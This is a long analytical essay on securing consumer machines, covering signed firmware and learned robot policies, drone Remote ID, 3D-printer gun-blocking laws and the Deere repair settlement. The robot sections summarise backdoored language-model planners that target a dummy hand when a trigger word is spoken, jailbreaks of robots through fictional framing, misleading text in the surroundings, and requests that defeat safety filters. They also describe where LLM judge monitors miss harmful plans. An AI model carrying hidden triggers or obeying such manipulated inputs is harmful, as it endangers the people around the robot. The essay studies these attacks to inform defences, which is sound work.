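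A signature threshold gives little protection if all eight root keys use 1024-bit RSA, because an attacker who can factor one can factor five. Kuppusamy and colleagues therefore recommended in 2018 that manufacturers use several signing and fingerprint algorithms, so that the system stays secure as long as one of them is unbroken. Samuel and colleagues had already called for different types of key in 2010, although their software supported only RSA.

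Requiring signatures from two algorithms has few of the drawbacks of requiring signatures from two people, because the same manufacturer or owner can produce both and nobody gains a veto. The robot needs more storage and takes slightly longer to check the signatures. One of the two algorithms could be SLH-DSA, which the US standards agency also approved in 2024. It is built only from fingerprint functions and depends on neither factoring nor the mathematics behind ML-DSA.

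Uptane can change signature algorithms gradually. Its guide explains that a device counts the signatures it can verify and ignores those it doesn't understand. A manufacturer can therefore sign each list with both an old key and a new one, send out software that understands the new algorithm, and then publish a root list without the old key. Until a robot receives that root list, someone who can forge the old signatures can still deceive it, and could even publish their own root list first. The manufacturer therefore has to finish the change before anyone can forge the old signatures.

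None of this can change the first start-up check, which is fixed in the chip. Designers can prepare for a broken algorithm or key by building in two algorithms, room for several keys and one-way switches that retire a broken key. If the chip supports only one algorithm and that algorithm fails, an intruder who gets into the robot can install start-up software that survives every later update, and the only fix is to replace the part. Owners could use the same weakness to install their own software after the manufacturer closes, much as Unitree owners have used flaws in their robots. A household that can't replace the part would probably be safest keeping the robot off the network.

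## Robots whose behaviour is learned

A robot's learned policy is a file, so a manufacturer can protect it the way phone and car update systems protect other software, by signing it, numbering it and rejecting old versions. But nobody can tell what a policy will do by reading it. In an ordinary program, an engineer can find the line that stops the arm when a sensor detects contact. A policy consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and no single weight encodes a rule such as "keep away from the child". In practice, people learn what a policy does by running it and watching, and a home presents more situations than anyone can test.

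Owners have ordinary reasons to change this file. Someone whose dishwasher opens in an unusual way may want to show the robot how to open it and retrain the policy on those demonstrations. Few people will ever rewrite a motor controller, but teaching a robot a chore is part of using it. The file also determines more of what robots do than it used to. *The case for physical AI safety*, a white paper, says that large learned models from companies such as Physical Intelligence and Nvidia have upended robotics.

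### What a fingerprint can detect

An intruder can replace the whole policy. The new file's fingerprint will differ from the original's, and a signature check will reject the file unless the intruder has a key the robot accepts.

Retraining keeps the file's structure but changes some or all of its numbers. The fingerprint also changes, and it changes just as completely when an owner teaches the robot about a dishwasher as when an intruder plants a hidden command. An owner who retrains often would get a mismatch after every lesson and might learn to dismiss it, as the operators at Petro Rabigh dismissed their alarms.

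An attacker can also leave the file alone and steer the robot through what it hears or sees, so the fingerprint still matches, the signature is still valid, and every start-up check passes.

Some robots split the policy between a large language model that runs on a company's server and a small set of extra weights that adapts the model to one robot's work. A fingerprint of the large model doesn't cover the extra weights, and the owner can't compute that fingerprint because the model's file is on the company's server.

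### The robot arm and the dummy hand

A robot arm at Binghamton University in New York cut a dummy hand instead of serving an apple because the request contained a secret word. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) was among the reports of the demonstration in October. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier research behind it, in which a language model turns a request into a list of steps for the robot to carry out. When the request contained the secret word, the last step targeted the hand.

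The robot was a UR5e industrial arm on a wheeled base, and the knife and hand were toys. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, the team's web page, has videos of one harmful run and one normal run on the real robot. The demonstration therefore shows that an arm can carry out such a plan, but not how reliably.

The success rates come from tests of planning alone. The team used seven open language models with up to eight billion weights and gave each two secret words. When a request contained one of the words, the plans included 97.3% to 100% of the harmful steps. On ordinary requests, the models almost never produced those steps.

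The team also ran five of the models in a household simulator, on six tasks such as reading a book and turning on a light. On average, the tampered models' task completion rate was two to seven percentage points higher than that of untampered ones, so someone testing whether the robot did its chores would not have noticed the tampering.

The hidden command was in the small set of extra weights, not in the large language model itself, so the main model's fingerprint would still have matched its publisher's. An attacker has to supply the training data or do the tuning, and then somebody has to put the trigger word into a request. The first requirement rules out most strangers, but in a home any visitor the robot listens to could say the word.

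The team discussed several defences in this work but tested none. Existing detectors tend to look for one word with an unusually strong link to one bad output, and that signal is weaker in a model with several secret words.

DeGeurin also mentions a defence from the same group, which *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes. A separate language model, the judge, reads the robot's plan and stops it if it looks harmful. The team started from 750 household plans and inserted 91 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave, but didn't test the judge on plans from the tampered models.

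When the judges read each plan as a whole, at least 90% of their alarms were correct, but the share of harmful plans they caught ranged from 51% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 96% for xAI's Grok-3-mini. Judging one step at a time helped the weaker models but made the stronger ones raise more false alarms. Only 69% of Grok-3-mini's alarms were then correct, and some judges flagged the robot merely for approaching a bin.

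If, for illustration, the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini would have stopped about 7% of the harmless plans when checking each plan as a whole, and about 43% when checking each step. A household that gives its robot 20 jobs a day would then see one or two needless refusals a day with whole-plan checks, and eight or nine with step-by-step checks. Newer models would probably do better. But this kind of check needs a written plan, and a policy that turns camera images directly into movements doesn't produce one.

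*Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes a hidden behaviour that depends on the robot's own history rather than a secret word. Across all combinations of robot, map and language model, with ten trials each, the attack failed only once, when a robot started so near the door that it left the room too early. While the behaviour was dormant, the robots often completed at least eight of their ten ordinary tasks.

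### Jailbreaks leave the file unchanged

Unitree owners use "jailbreak" to mean a tool that gives them root access. In AI research, the word usually means an input that gets a language model to break its safety rules, and using one requires no access to the robot's software.

*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) reports a test on a real robot directed by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers chose 20 harmful instructions in four categories, such as privacy violations, and used an automated method to disguise them. Eighteen got past the security checks, and the robot carried out 12 of those, including clipping the hair of a toy figure. The other six failed in execution, but a more skilful robot might have managed them.

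GPT-4o was an old model by then, so the rate may not hold for newer ones, but the problem has persisted through several generations. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes an earlier attack that succeeded every time on three systems, including a Unitree Go2 connected to GPT-3.5. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that robots refused openly violent commands but complied when researchers presented the same kind of request as fiction.

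A robot could accept instructions only from members of the household. This would stop a visitor from persuading it to cause harm, but misleading text in the robot's surroundings can also steer it, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026). Telling the robot's model to halt whenever it learns of a danger would let anyone stop the robot with a false warning.

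### What a signature on a model certifies

As with other software, a valid signature on a policy shows where the file came from. It does not show how the robot will behave, what data the model learned from, or whether a supplier planted something in it. If a company bought training data that contained a hidden command, it could sign the resulting model in good faith and every signature check would pass. Owner keys have the same limit, because an owner who retrains a robot on demonstrations downloaded from strangers may unknowingly introduce a hidden command and then sign the model.

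VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks* recommends keeping a signed record of each model from training to installation and comparing its weights with known fingerprints before every update. VicOne, which sells robot security, also warns against relying on firmware signing alone. The warning is right, because a signature doesn't show whether a model's training was tampered with. However, VicOne's example, the flaw in Unitree's update files, is a poor one, because Unitree had encrypted those files, not signed them. The signed record is most useful after someone discovers a bad model, when the manufacturer needs to know which robots have it.

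VicOne also suggests monitoring the robot's behaviour and raising an alert if, for example, the distance it keeps from obstacles suddenly shifts by half a metre. This would catch a lasting change in behaviour, but not a command that stays dormant until someone says the trigger word.

### An open policy above a locked safety layer

If nobody can certify the policy, the robot could limit what any policy can do. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a 2026 position paper, argues for safety modules separate from the learned model. Barez likewise wants protections that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter.

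A manufacturer could lock only a small layer between the policy and the motors that limits speed, force and position, and leave the policy open for owners to retrain. An intruder who replaced the policy would still face those limits. Linksys took a similar approach with its routers, locking only the radio data.

Engineers call a layer of this kind a safety filter. Many times a second, the policy proposes a movement, u_ref. The filter computes a number φ from the robot's distance to an obstacle and, in many designs, its speed. When φ is negative, the robot is safe and the proposal goes through unchanged. When φ rises above zero, a simple type of filter replaces the proposal:

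choose the u closest to u_ref for which dφ/dt ≤ −η

Here η is the rate at which φ must fall, so it sets how quickly the robot must get out of danger. If the mathematical model of the robot is right and a suitable u exists, φ will fall at that rate, whichever network made the proposal.

Bao, Li and colleagues showed in *Not an Accident* (October 2026) that this can still end in a collision. For example, an arm moving at 1 metre per second, 5 centimetres from an obstacle, must slow down at 10 metres per second squared to stop in time. If the filter requires only 5, the arm needs 10 centimetres to stop and hits the obstacle. If the filter requires 10 but the motors can supply only 8, no permitted movement meets the requirement and the filter produces no solution. At half the speed, the arm would need to slow down at only 2.5. The filter that requires 5 would then stop it in time, but the filter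 that requires 10 would still produce no solution.

The researchers tested seven types of filter in simulation. They took tasks that a humanoid completed safely and inserted one extra request, such as reaching to another point first. The robot carried out the extra request without trouble, but it began the original task in a different posture or at a different speed, then hit the obstacle or got stuck. They found such failures for all seven filters. They then picked one case per filter at random and reproduced the failures on a real Unitree G1, using only its upper body and a single fixed obstacle.

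In one simulated case, raising η at first prevented the collision. Raising it further made the arm collide again, because the part nearest the obstacle switched between the wrist and the elbow, and some of these parts couldn't move away fast enough. The safe range for η was narrow and would differ for another task or room.

The attack goes through the robot's normal interface and changes no software. But the attacker has to know the filter's settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's next task. That information would be hard to get for a robot in a stranger's kitchen, though easier for one in a restaurant.

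The size of the problem is unclear. Bao and colleagues count 35 scenarios in their text and 40 in their results table. They write in the abstract that their search program found three times as many attacks as random guessing, but their totals, 3,277 and 1,760, give a ratio of 1.86. They also deliberately chose vulnerable scenarios, and acknowledge that they can't say how common such scenarios are.

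If η were in a locked layer, the manufacturer would have to set it without knowing the owner's home. Letting owners change η only in the cautious direction wouldn't work, because there may not be one. A cap on arm speed is simpler. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a quarter, so a manufacturer could let owners lower the cap but not raise it.

The safety layer also stays small only if it does not have to detect people. Limits on speed, force and joint position need only the motors' own sensors and can run on the motor controllers. Keeping the robot out of a zone around a person requires cameras and software that recognises people. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a humanoid for workplaces, uses a dedicated Nvidia chip and "proprietary AI algorithms" for this. The safety layer may therefore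 contain a learned model that is as hard to inspect as the policy it supervises.

### A balancing robot has no simple stop

When an industrial arm misbehaves, someone can cut its power, and brakes can hold its joints in place. A walking humanoid stopped the same way falls over. Mid-step, its weight is often already ahead of the foot on the ground, and it needs the next step to catch itself. If its joints go limp it collapses, and if they lock it topples. With its centre of mass 80 centimetres above the floor, a stiff robot that leans by one degree will lean by about 17 degrees a second later.

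Barez proposes a physical emergency brake in addition to the forbidden zones. It would work well on a humanoid's arms but badly on its legs. Bao and colleagues point out that existing emergency stops, or switching to a fixed recovery pose, can cause a fall or a collision.

To stop, a humanoid must finish its step, get both feet on the ground and lower itself. Agility's Digit 5, for example, can move out of the way, stand still or lower itself to a seated position when it detects people. In Agility's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

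Stopping this way requires power, working sensors and a balance program throughout the movement. If the owner can replace the balance program, a bad replacement can disable the safe stop. The manufacturer could add a locked backup that takes over when the owner's policy fails, but the backup would have to recover from whatever posture and speed the policy had reached, and Bao and colleagues' filters failed at a similar problem.

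A locked layer could avoid this problem by keeping the owner's policy within postures and speeds from which the backup is known to recover. The robot would then do less than its motors allow, and would probably lose jumps and spins first. This may be one reason Unitree disables some movements on its consumer humanoids.

### What the safety standards require

Safety standards lag behind machines already on sale. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* explains that ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, assumes an arm fixed to the floor inside a guarded cell. BSI, Britain's standards body, notes that companies already use industrial robots that must actively balance, although existing standards don't address such robots.

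A new standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1 (*Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It describes them as machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a home.

The 2014 standard ISO 13482 covers household robots. According to ISO's *Safety requirements for service robots*, a revision had reached the approval stage, and it takes physical contact between people and robots into account. But *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026) reports that the revision sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, considers this a serious gap.

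A locked layer needs numerical limits on speed and force. If the standard doesn't supply them, each manufacturer sets its own, and owners have no independent figure for judging whether a limit protects people or just restricts a cheaper model.

### Should weights have a stronger lock than other software?

A manufacturer could argue that a robot's weights deserve the strongest lock because, unlike a chatbot's, they move a machine that can injure people. Barez gives an example that supports this argument. A robot tilts a kettle in the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a limit on speed or force cannot block one without blocking the other. Telling them apart takes judgement, which in these robots comes from the learned model. An owner who retrains the model can damage that judgement without meaning to.

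Physical capability justifies locking the walking program as strongly as the weights, because anyone with root access to the main computer controls the same limbs. Nobody, including the manufacturer, can tell what the weights do by reading them, which sets them apart from the program. The tampered models at Binghamton would have passed tests of ordinary chores, so a manufacturer that relied on such tests would have signed and locked them.

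The lock would also fail to stop most of the attacks described so far. Neither jailbreaks nor Bao and colleagues' extra requests change the weights. The Binghamton command was in place before the robot was put to work, so a lock would have prevented the owner from removing it. A lock does stop an intruder with root access from installing a different policy, but so would an owner key kept off the robot. The manufacturer's lock adds only the ability to prevent an owner from installing a harmful model, whether carelessly or on purpose.

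But withholding a policy's weights also limits outside testing. The Binghamton team could test only open models because it had no access to the weights of proprietary ones. An owner with a usable copy of a policy, or a researcher working for the owner, can test its responses to thousands of requests on a computer without running the robot.

The team's figures suggest this could work. In a version with ten secret words, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 2.5% of the time. If each unrelated word had an independent 2.5% chance, trying 200 of them would set off the plan at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 99%. A wrong word might never set off a better-hidden command, and a command that depends on the robot's history, as in *Silent Sabotage*, might not be triggered by words at all. But an owner who can only talk to a locked robot would have to run the same 200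 trials with a real arm.

A manufacturer can let outsiders examine a policy's weights without letting them change the policy on the robot, by signing the file but not encrypting it. Outsiders could then test the policy, while the robot would still reject altered copies. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to encrypt the weights, since a rival could otherwise copy a model that was expensive to train. Readable software also helps attackers. Bao and colleagues assume an attacker who buys an identical robot and studies it. Such an attacker can often get past encryption too, whereas most owners can't.

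To remove a hidden command, an owner has to be able to install a clean policy as well as examine the weights. The weights could therefore have the same lock as the rest of the main computer, which would accept an owner key after someone pressed a button on the robot. The motor controllers would keep their locked limits and let an untested policy move the robot only slowly, like any other experimental software. Even a slow robot can spill a kettle, so an owner who has just retrained one should keep it away from hot water until they have watched it work for a while. The same precaution is sensible with the factory's policy, because nobody has read its weights either.

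## Drones and 3D printers: laws that limit the owner

Some owners will cooperate with a robot's safety measures, for example by keeping a newly retrained robot away from hot water. Others may want to fly a drone near an airport or print a gun, and a lock meant to stop them has to withstand someone who can work on the machine for as long as they like. Open firmware makes this harder because the owner can remove the restriction from the code and install the modified version. American lawmakers have written such restrictions anyway, first for drones and in 2026 for 3D printers.

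### Remote ID

Since 16 September 2023, federal regulations (eCFR) have required most drones flown in the United States to broadcast a signal called Remote ID. The signal gives the drone's identity (usually a serial number), position and speed, and the position of the person flying it. Anyone nearby can receive it on a phone, and police can match the number to a registered owner. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) gives safety, national security and law enforcement as the reasons for the rule.

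Remote ID works like a number plate. It doesn't limit what a drone can do, but an owner who plans to break the law has a reason to remove it. A drone with built-in Remote ID must therefore test the equipment before each flight and be unable to take off if the test fails. According to CustomsMobile, which reproduces federal regulations, manufacturers must also design the drone in a way that "reduces the ability of a person to tamper" with the function, though the rule doesn't specify by how much.

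ASTM International, which writes technical standards for industry, proposed a remote identification standard under which manufacturers would hide certain settings from the user. The FAA found this inadequate in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) and accepted the standard only with added requirements. Manufacturers must protect the identification broadcast from alteration by "any person", which includes the drone's owner, and make the equipment harder to modify physically.

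### How ArduPilot met the tamper rule

ArduPilot is a free, open-source autopilot program for drones and other vehicles. A company that sells drones running it has to protect Remote ID even though customers can modify and rebuild the program. sUAS News' *ArduPilot RemoteID Support* (2022) lists the settings to lock. One turns Remote ID on, and another stops the drone from arming its motors until Remote ID works. The list also includes the choice of satellite receiver, presumably because Remote ID would broadcast any false position the receiver supplied.

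ArduPilot's developers wrote firmware for a small, separate transmitter board. ArduPilot's *Remote ID (aka Drone ID)* explains that a manufacturer can lock the board's settings, temporarily or permanently, before selling the drone. Once locked, the board accepts new settings only in commands signed with the right key, and new firmware only through a signed update. The lock is optional, and a copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms describes several levels, the lowest of which skips the checks on updates.

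The autopilot also needs protection because it controls whether the motors start. ArduPilot's *Building Firmware for Production* describes read-only settings and a special identification number for drones with Remote ID. The start-up program rejects firmware built for a different number. The number isn't secret, so this check stops an owner who tries to load the ordinary version out of habit, but probably not a determined one. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* describes a stronger option, in which the autopilot runs only firmware signed with the builder's key or ArduPilot's. A selected senior developer can use ArduPilot's key to rescue a drone in an emergency.

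The manufacturer decides how much the owner can still change. If it locks only the transmitter and a list of settings, the owner can retune how the drone flies and install other ArduPilot versions that support Remote ID. If it signs everything with its own key, it closes the whole autopilot to protect one broadcast, much as TP-Link closed its routers to protect the radio limits. In the forum thread *ArduPilot OpenDroneID Support*, a developer argues that the rule requires only some reduction in people's ability to tamper, and that each vendor can choose how much.

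*Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* defines a home-built drone as one that an individual built solely for education or recreation. The builder doesn't have to meet the manufacturing rules, but the drone must still broadcast Remote ID, usually from an attached ready-made module. One contributor to the thread *Offical Copter Release with Remote ID Support* likes this arrangement because the autopilot's firmware remains as easy to update as before, but notes that such a module can't prevent takeoff when the signal fails.

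Ordinary receivers also can't verify who sent a signal. *TBRD* (2025) proposes a remedy based on TESLA, a method that Europe's Galileo navigation satellites also use. The sender prepares a chain of keys in which each key is the fingerprint of the next one:

K[i] = H(K[i+1])

The sender commits to the start of the chain of keys in advance. It tags each message using a key that it reveals a little later. A phone that recorded the message can then check that the key belongs to the chain and that the tag matches. Like the key in Unitree's robots, this key is shared, but only once it is too late to forge a message with it. A verified signal would still prove only which drone sent it, not that the position is correct. Verification also wouldn't help against a drone whose owner has unplugged the transmitter.

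### DJI replaces its blocks with warnings

DJI restricted its drones more than the law required. The drones compared their satellite position with a map of no-fly zones and would not enter them (Fortune, 2015). On 13 January 2025, the company replaced these blocks with warnings in the United States. Its app would no longer stop anyone from flying over airports, nuclear power plants or wildfires, though doing so without permission remained illegal (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*).

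DJI (2025) said the change aligned its system with the FAA's map data and the aims of Remote ID, and that it had made the same change in the European Union in 2024. According to Newsshooter, the company described the system from the start as "an educational – not an enforcement – tool", which is hard to reconcile with a drone that refused to enter some areas. Remote ID is a better reason for the change, because the manufacturer has less need to enforce airspace rules itself if police can find the pilot. Pilots who already have the FAA's permission also no longer need DJI to unlock the area.

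The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) questioned whether pilots would follow the rules, since an unauthorised DJI drone had just hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. That collision happened on 9 January, four days before DJI removed the zones, so it is evidence of gaps in the old system and doesn't show that the new one is worse. There doesn't seem to be any published count of DJI flights into restricted areas before and after the change. Sighting reports wouldn't settle whether such flights increased, because a pilot who glimpses a drone from a cockpit can rarely tell who made it.

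A company can also remove a voluntary block itself, as DJI did, so owners don't have to hack it.

### The 2026 printer bills

A 3D printer builds an object by laying down thin layers of material, usually plastic. A program called a slicer divides the design into layers and turns them into a list of movements, which the printer's firmware carries out. According to Tom's Hardware, the firmware in most consumer printers is based on the open-source programs Marlin or Klipper.

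The same printers can make gun parts. Lieb (2026) reports in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* that federal authorities received about 1,600 privately made crime guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. These Justice Department figures don't show how many of the guns were 3D-printed. Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group, found that recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024, but without the starting number, that percentage gives little idea of how many were recovered.

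New York was the first state to require blocking technology in 3D printers. The requirement was part of the state budget, which became law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). New York State's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* defines blocking technology as "hardware, software, firmware, or other integrated technological measures" that keep a printer from starting a job until an algorithm has checked the file for gun parts. The definition of a printer includes machines that cut objects out of solid material. A working group has to recommend standards, but if it finds the technology infeasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group finds it feasible.

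New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans the sale of printers without the block, starting a year after the rules. The statutory steps take about three years (90 days to convene the group, a year for its report, nine months for the rules and another year before the ban), so the ban could begin around mid-2029. Licensed gunsmiths can apply for an exception.

California's bill, AB 2047, changed much more on its way through the legislature. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, and Everytown sponsored it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June version, which would have banned the sale of printers without the block from December 2029, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. That version would also have made disabling the block with intent to make firearms a misdemeanour.

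The text that became law on 26 September, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), contains neither the fixed date nor the misdemeanour. From July 2027 at the latest, California's justice department must check every quarter whether ASTM, the body whose drone standard the FAA found too weak, has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to issue requirements, and the sales ban starts a year after that. The ban could begin as late as mid-2030 if ASTM publishes in mid-2027, or mid-2032 if it publishes just before the department's duty to check ends in July 2029. In *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, Stevenson thinks ASTM is very unlikely to publish a standard, which would leave the law without effect.

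Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) was the strictest. It would have required 3D printers to have a block that even "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat, and would have made a company's violation a felony. The bill died on 12 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026). The governor signed a companion bill, HB 2320, twelve days later. Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* explains that whether someone violates this law depends on their intent, and that it hardly affects normal use of printers.

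Colorado's House Bill 1144 also targets people, by prohibiting them from printing guns and certain components. Its sponsors wanted to ban distributing the design files too. According to the Craig Daily Press article *To avoid governor’s veto, Colorado Democrats drop key provision*, they dropped that ban because the governor would not have signed the bill.

### Supporters and open-firmware developers

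Supporters argue that printers let people who can't legally buy a gun, such as children and convicted felons, make one at home. Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes their bet that the extra effort will discourage most would-be makers even if some get round the block. That is a reasonable bet, since many people give up on tasks that take an afternoon of reading, but nobody has measured how many would give up here.

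Bauer-Kahan's example is less persuasive. Police in Santa Rosa had seized three 3D printers and 167 firearms, 150 of them with obliterated serial numbers. Those 150 guns once had serial numbers, so most of the guns probably came from a factory, and a block on the printers would not have prevented their manufacture.

EFF (2026) argues that the technology can't work because people can alter a design or split it into pieces until the software no longer recognises it. A company that sells shape-searching software told Lieb that the method is mature. But Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, said that "it's not going to work", even though his association supports the New York and California legislation.

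The block will also stop harmless objects. Rory Mir of EFF gives the example of an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles a part for turning a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. Suppose, for illustration, that one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of everything else. Out of a million jobs, it would stop 95 of the 100 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects. California's June version called for limits on both kinds of error but did not specify them.

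Open-firmware developers object mainly to losing control of their printers. In the versions of California's bill that CalMatters reproduces, disabling the block was an offence only if the owner intended to make firearms or to pass on the modified printer. Someone who installed Marlin to get smoother prints and kept the printer would not have committed it, so EFF overstated the effect of the original bill when it wrote that punishing owners who disabled the block in effect criminalised third-party firmware. The duty on manufacturers was the bigger threat to open firmware.

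### A printer that runs any software

Washington's bill listed three ways to build the block, and California's June version was similar. In the first, the printer's firmware inspects every job. An owner could remove the block by installing a version of Marlin without the inspection, so the printer would have to reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. It could not accept an owner key, because the owner could use it to sign such a version. The firmware receives a list of movements, not the original design, so it would have to reconstruct the object's shape, which is a lot of work for the small processor in a cheap printer.

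In the second, the printer accepts jobs from only one slicer, which does the inspecting. This excludes independent slicers, and the printer still needs locked firmware, because otherwise the owner could remove the requirement.

The third lets several approved slicers prove their identity with a digital signature. An open-source slicer can't do this alone, because signing requires a secret key and anyone could read a key stored in public code. It would have to send each design to a server that inspects the file and signs it. Fabbaloo points out that some manufacturers are legally required to work offline. In July, EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* criticized the bill's exception for open-source tools because it applied only to tools that included the block.

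Linksys could lock its routers' radio data and ArduPilot could lock a transmitter because each function had its own component. A printer has no separate component to lock, since it makes a gun part with the same motors and nozzle, and similar movements, as a shelf bracket. Requiring a block on printing gun parts to withstand a skilled owner therefore amounts to banning open firmware. Even a ban would not be enough to prevent such printing because, as EFF notes, a buyer can build a printer from widely available equipment.

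The two laws that passed may be milder, because they regulate sales. Neither New York's sections on blocking nor California's final text makes it an offence for owners to replace the firmware after the sale. A manufacturer could try selling a printer with the block installed and an official way to replace it. New York might not allow this, because its working group has to recommend safeguards against circumvention.

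Owners would also face restrictions when selling their printers. New York's ban covers any person who sells or delivers a printer, so an owner who had installed Marlin would presumably have to restore the blocking firmware first. California's summer version exempted private resale, which EFF welcomed. The final text omits that exemption, but the justice department can add exceptions.

### Blocking, identifying or punishing

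A block loses much of its value if the minority who evade it include the people it was meant to stop. It also weakens over time, because one skilled person can publish modified firmware that thousands of others install. The harm spreads further with guns, because a single unblocked printer can make gun parts for many buyers.

A block would suit a walking robot better than a 3D printer. An owner who removes a robot's force limit endangers the people near that one robot, but doesn't produce anything that others can carry away. The block would also be harder to evade, because the owner would have to defeat or replace the controllers in many joints, and few people could build a humanoid from spare parts. A motor controller can also measure the speed and force that distinguish a punch from a handshake, whereas a printer's motors behave much the same for a gun part and a bracket.

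The block would still not stop an owner determined to hurt someone, who could give a slow robot a knife or use a simpler weapon. The friction argument works best for careless owners, such as a teenager who wants to see the robot jump in the living room. A limit that takes real effort to remove would stop most of them, and the rest of the robot's software could stay open.

A drone owner can escape identification completely by switching off Remote ID, but when nearly every lawful drone broadcasts, police who notice one that doesn't have a reason to look for its pilot. They must first detect it some other way, such as by radar or through a witness. The burden falls on honest pilots, whose position anyone nearby can see.

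Broadcasting a serial number could work for robots on a pavement, where a passer-by hurt by a delivery robot needs to know whose it was. Inside a home, it would mostly let the neighbours learn that the family owns an expensive machine. A visitor can already see the robot and usually knows the owner, but can't see whether somebody has removed its limits. A warning light that the owner's software can't turn off would therefore be more useful there than a serial number.

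Punishing the act, as Washington and Colorado chose to do, places almost no burden on lawful owners and leaves their firmware alone. Only people whom police don't catch escape it. Police can intervene early with printed guns because making one is itself a crime, and they may find the gun before anyone fires it. With a robot, the first visible sign of trouble may be an injury. A legislature could let police act sooner by making it a crime to remove a safety limit and then run the robot around other people, much as California's June version punished disabling a block only when the owner meant to make guns. An owner who experimented in an empty garage would commit no crime.

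Courts would have to know who removed the limit, since it could have been an intruder or a previous owner. The answer also matters for compensation, which European law ties partly to who modified a product. ArduPilot's signed settings suggest a way to find out. A robot's motor controllers could accept a higher limit only in a command signed with the owner key, and store that command where the main computer couldn't erase it. An investigator could then tell which key had approved the change. An owner could still claim that someone had stolen the key, so the controllers should also record whether somebody pressed the button on the robot.

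## Tractors and trains that only the manufacturer could repair

The drone and printer laws restrict owners. Right-to-repair laws restrict manufacturers, but they give owners less control over software than the name suggests. Three separate powers are involved:

- Diagnosing a machine means reading its fault codes and sensor data to find out what is wrong.
- Restoring it means returning it to the condition its manufacturer designed, which can include loading the manufacturer's software onto a new part.
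- Changing its function means making it do something the manufacturer didn't intend, or stopping it from doing something the manufacturer did.

If a humanoid's knee fails, the owner can diagnose the fault by reading the error and restore the knee by fitting a new motor. Raising the knee's top speed would change its function. Repair laws generally cover diagnosis and restoration but not changes of function. This limit fits the usual safety concerns, but it doesn't help owners when the manufacturer's own software is the problem.

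### How Deere kept repairs with its dealers

Deere & Company, the American manufacturer of John Deere tractors and combine harvesters, uses electronic control units in its machines like those in cars. A mechanic can bolt in a new unit, but it won't work properly until someone loads Deere's software onto it and matches it to that machine. This is called parts pairing, where software lets a replacement part work only after the manufacturer approves it.

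Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, a law firm's summary of the case, explains that the matching required a program called Service ADVISOR. According to the government's complaint, Deere gave the full version only to its authorised dealers and sold farmers and independent mechanics a reduced version that could not reprogram control units or access Deere's troubleshooting database. A farmer who had the right part and knew how to fit it still had to wait for a dealer's technician.

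Manufacturers defend such restrictions on grounds of safety, emissions and theft. A badly programmed tractor might ignore the switch that stops its machinery when the driver leaves the seat. An owner with a reprogramming tool could turn off the equipment that cleans the exhaust, and a thief could use the same tool to start a stolen machine.

Farmers answer that they want their tractors to work as they did when new, and that they can lose part of a crop to a few days' delay during harvest. Thousands of dealer technicians already had the full tool, so Deere evidently thought they could manage the danger. The complaint also cited internal documents in which Deere treated the restrictions as a way to sell more parts. This shows that Deere had another reason to keep the restrictions, though it doesn't prove that the safety reasons were false.

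### The Federal Trade Commission's case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, and five states sued Deere in January 2025. Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, reports that Deere called the case baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repairs because its dealers did them. In June 2025, at an early stage of the case, Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument because Deere decided who could have the repair tool. He did not rule on whether the government's allegations were true.

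The parties settled on 8 July 2026. Deere signed the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) without admitting or denying the allegations. The order requires Deere, for ten years, to offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers on "fair and reasonable" terms that take into account what farmers can afford. According to the FTC, this includes the ability to pair newly installed electronic parts. Deere must also offer new repair tools to everyone once more than half of its US dealer locations have them.

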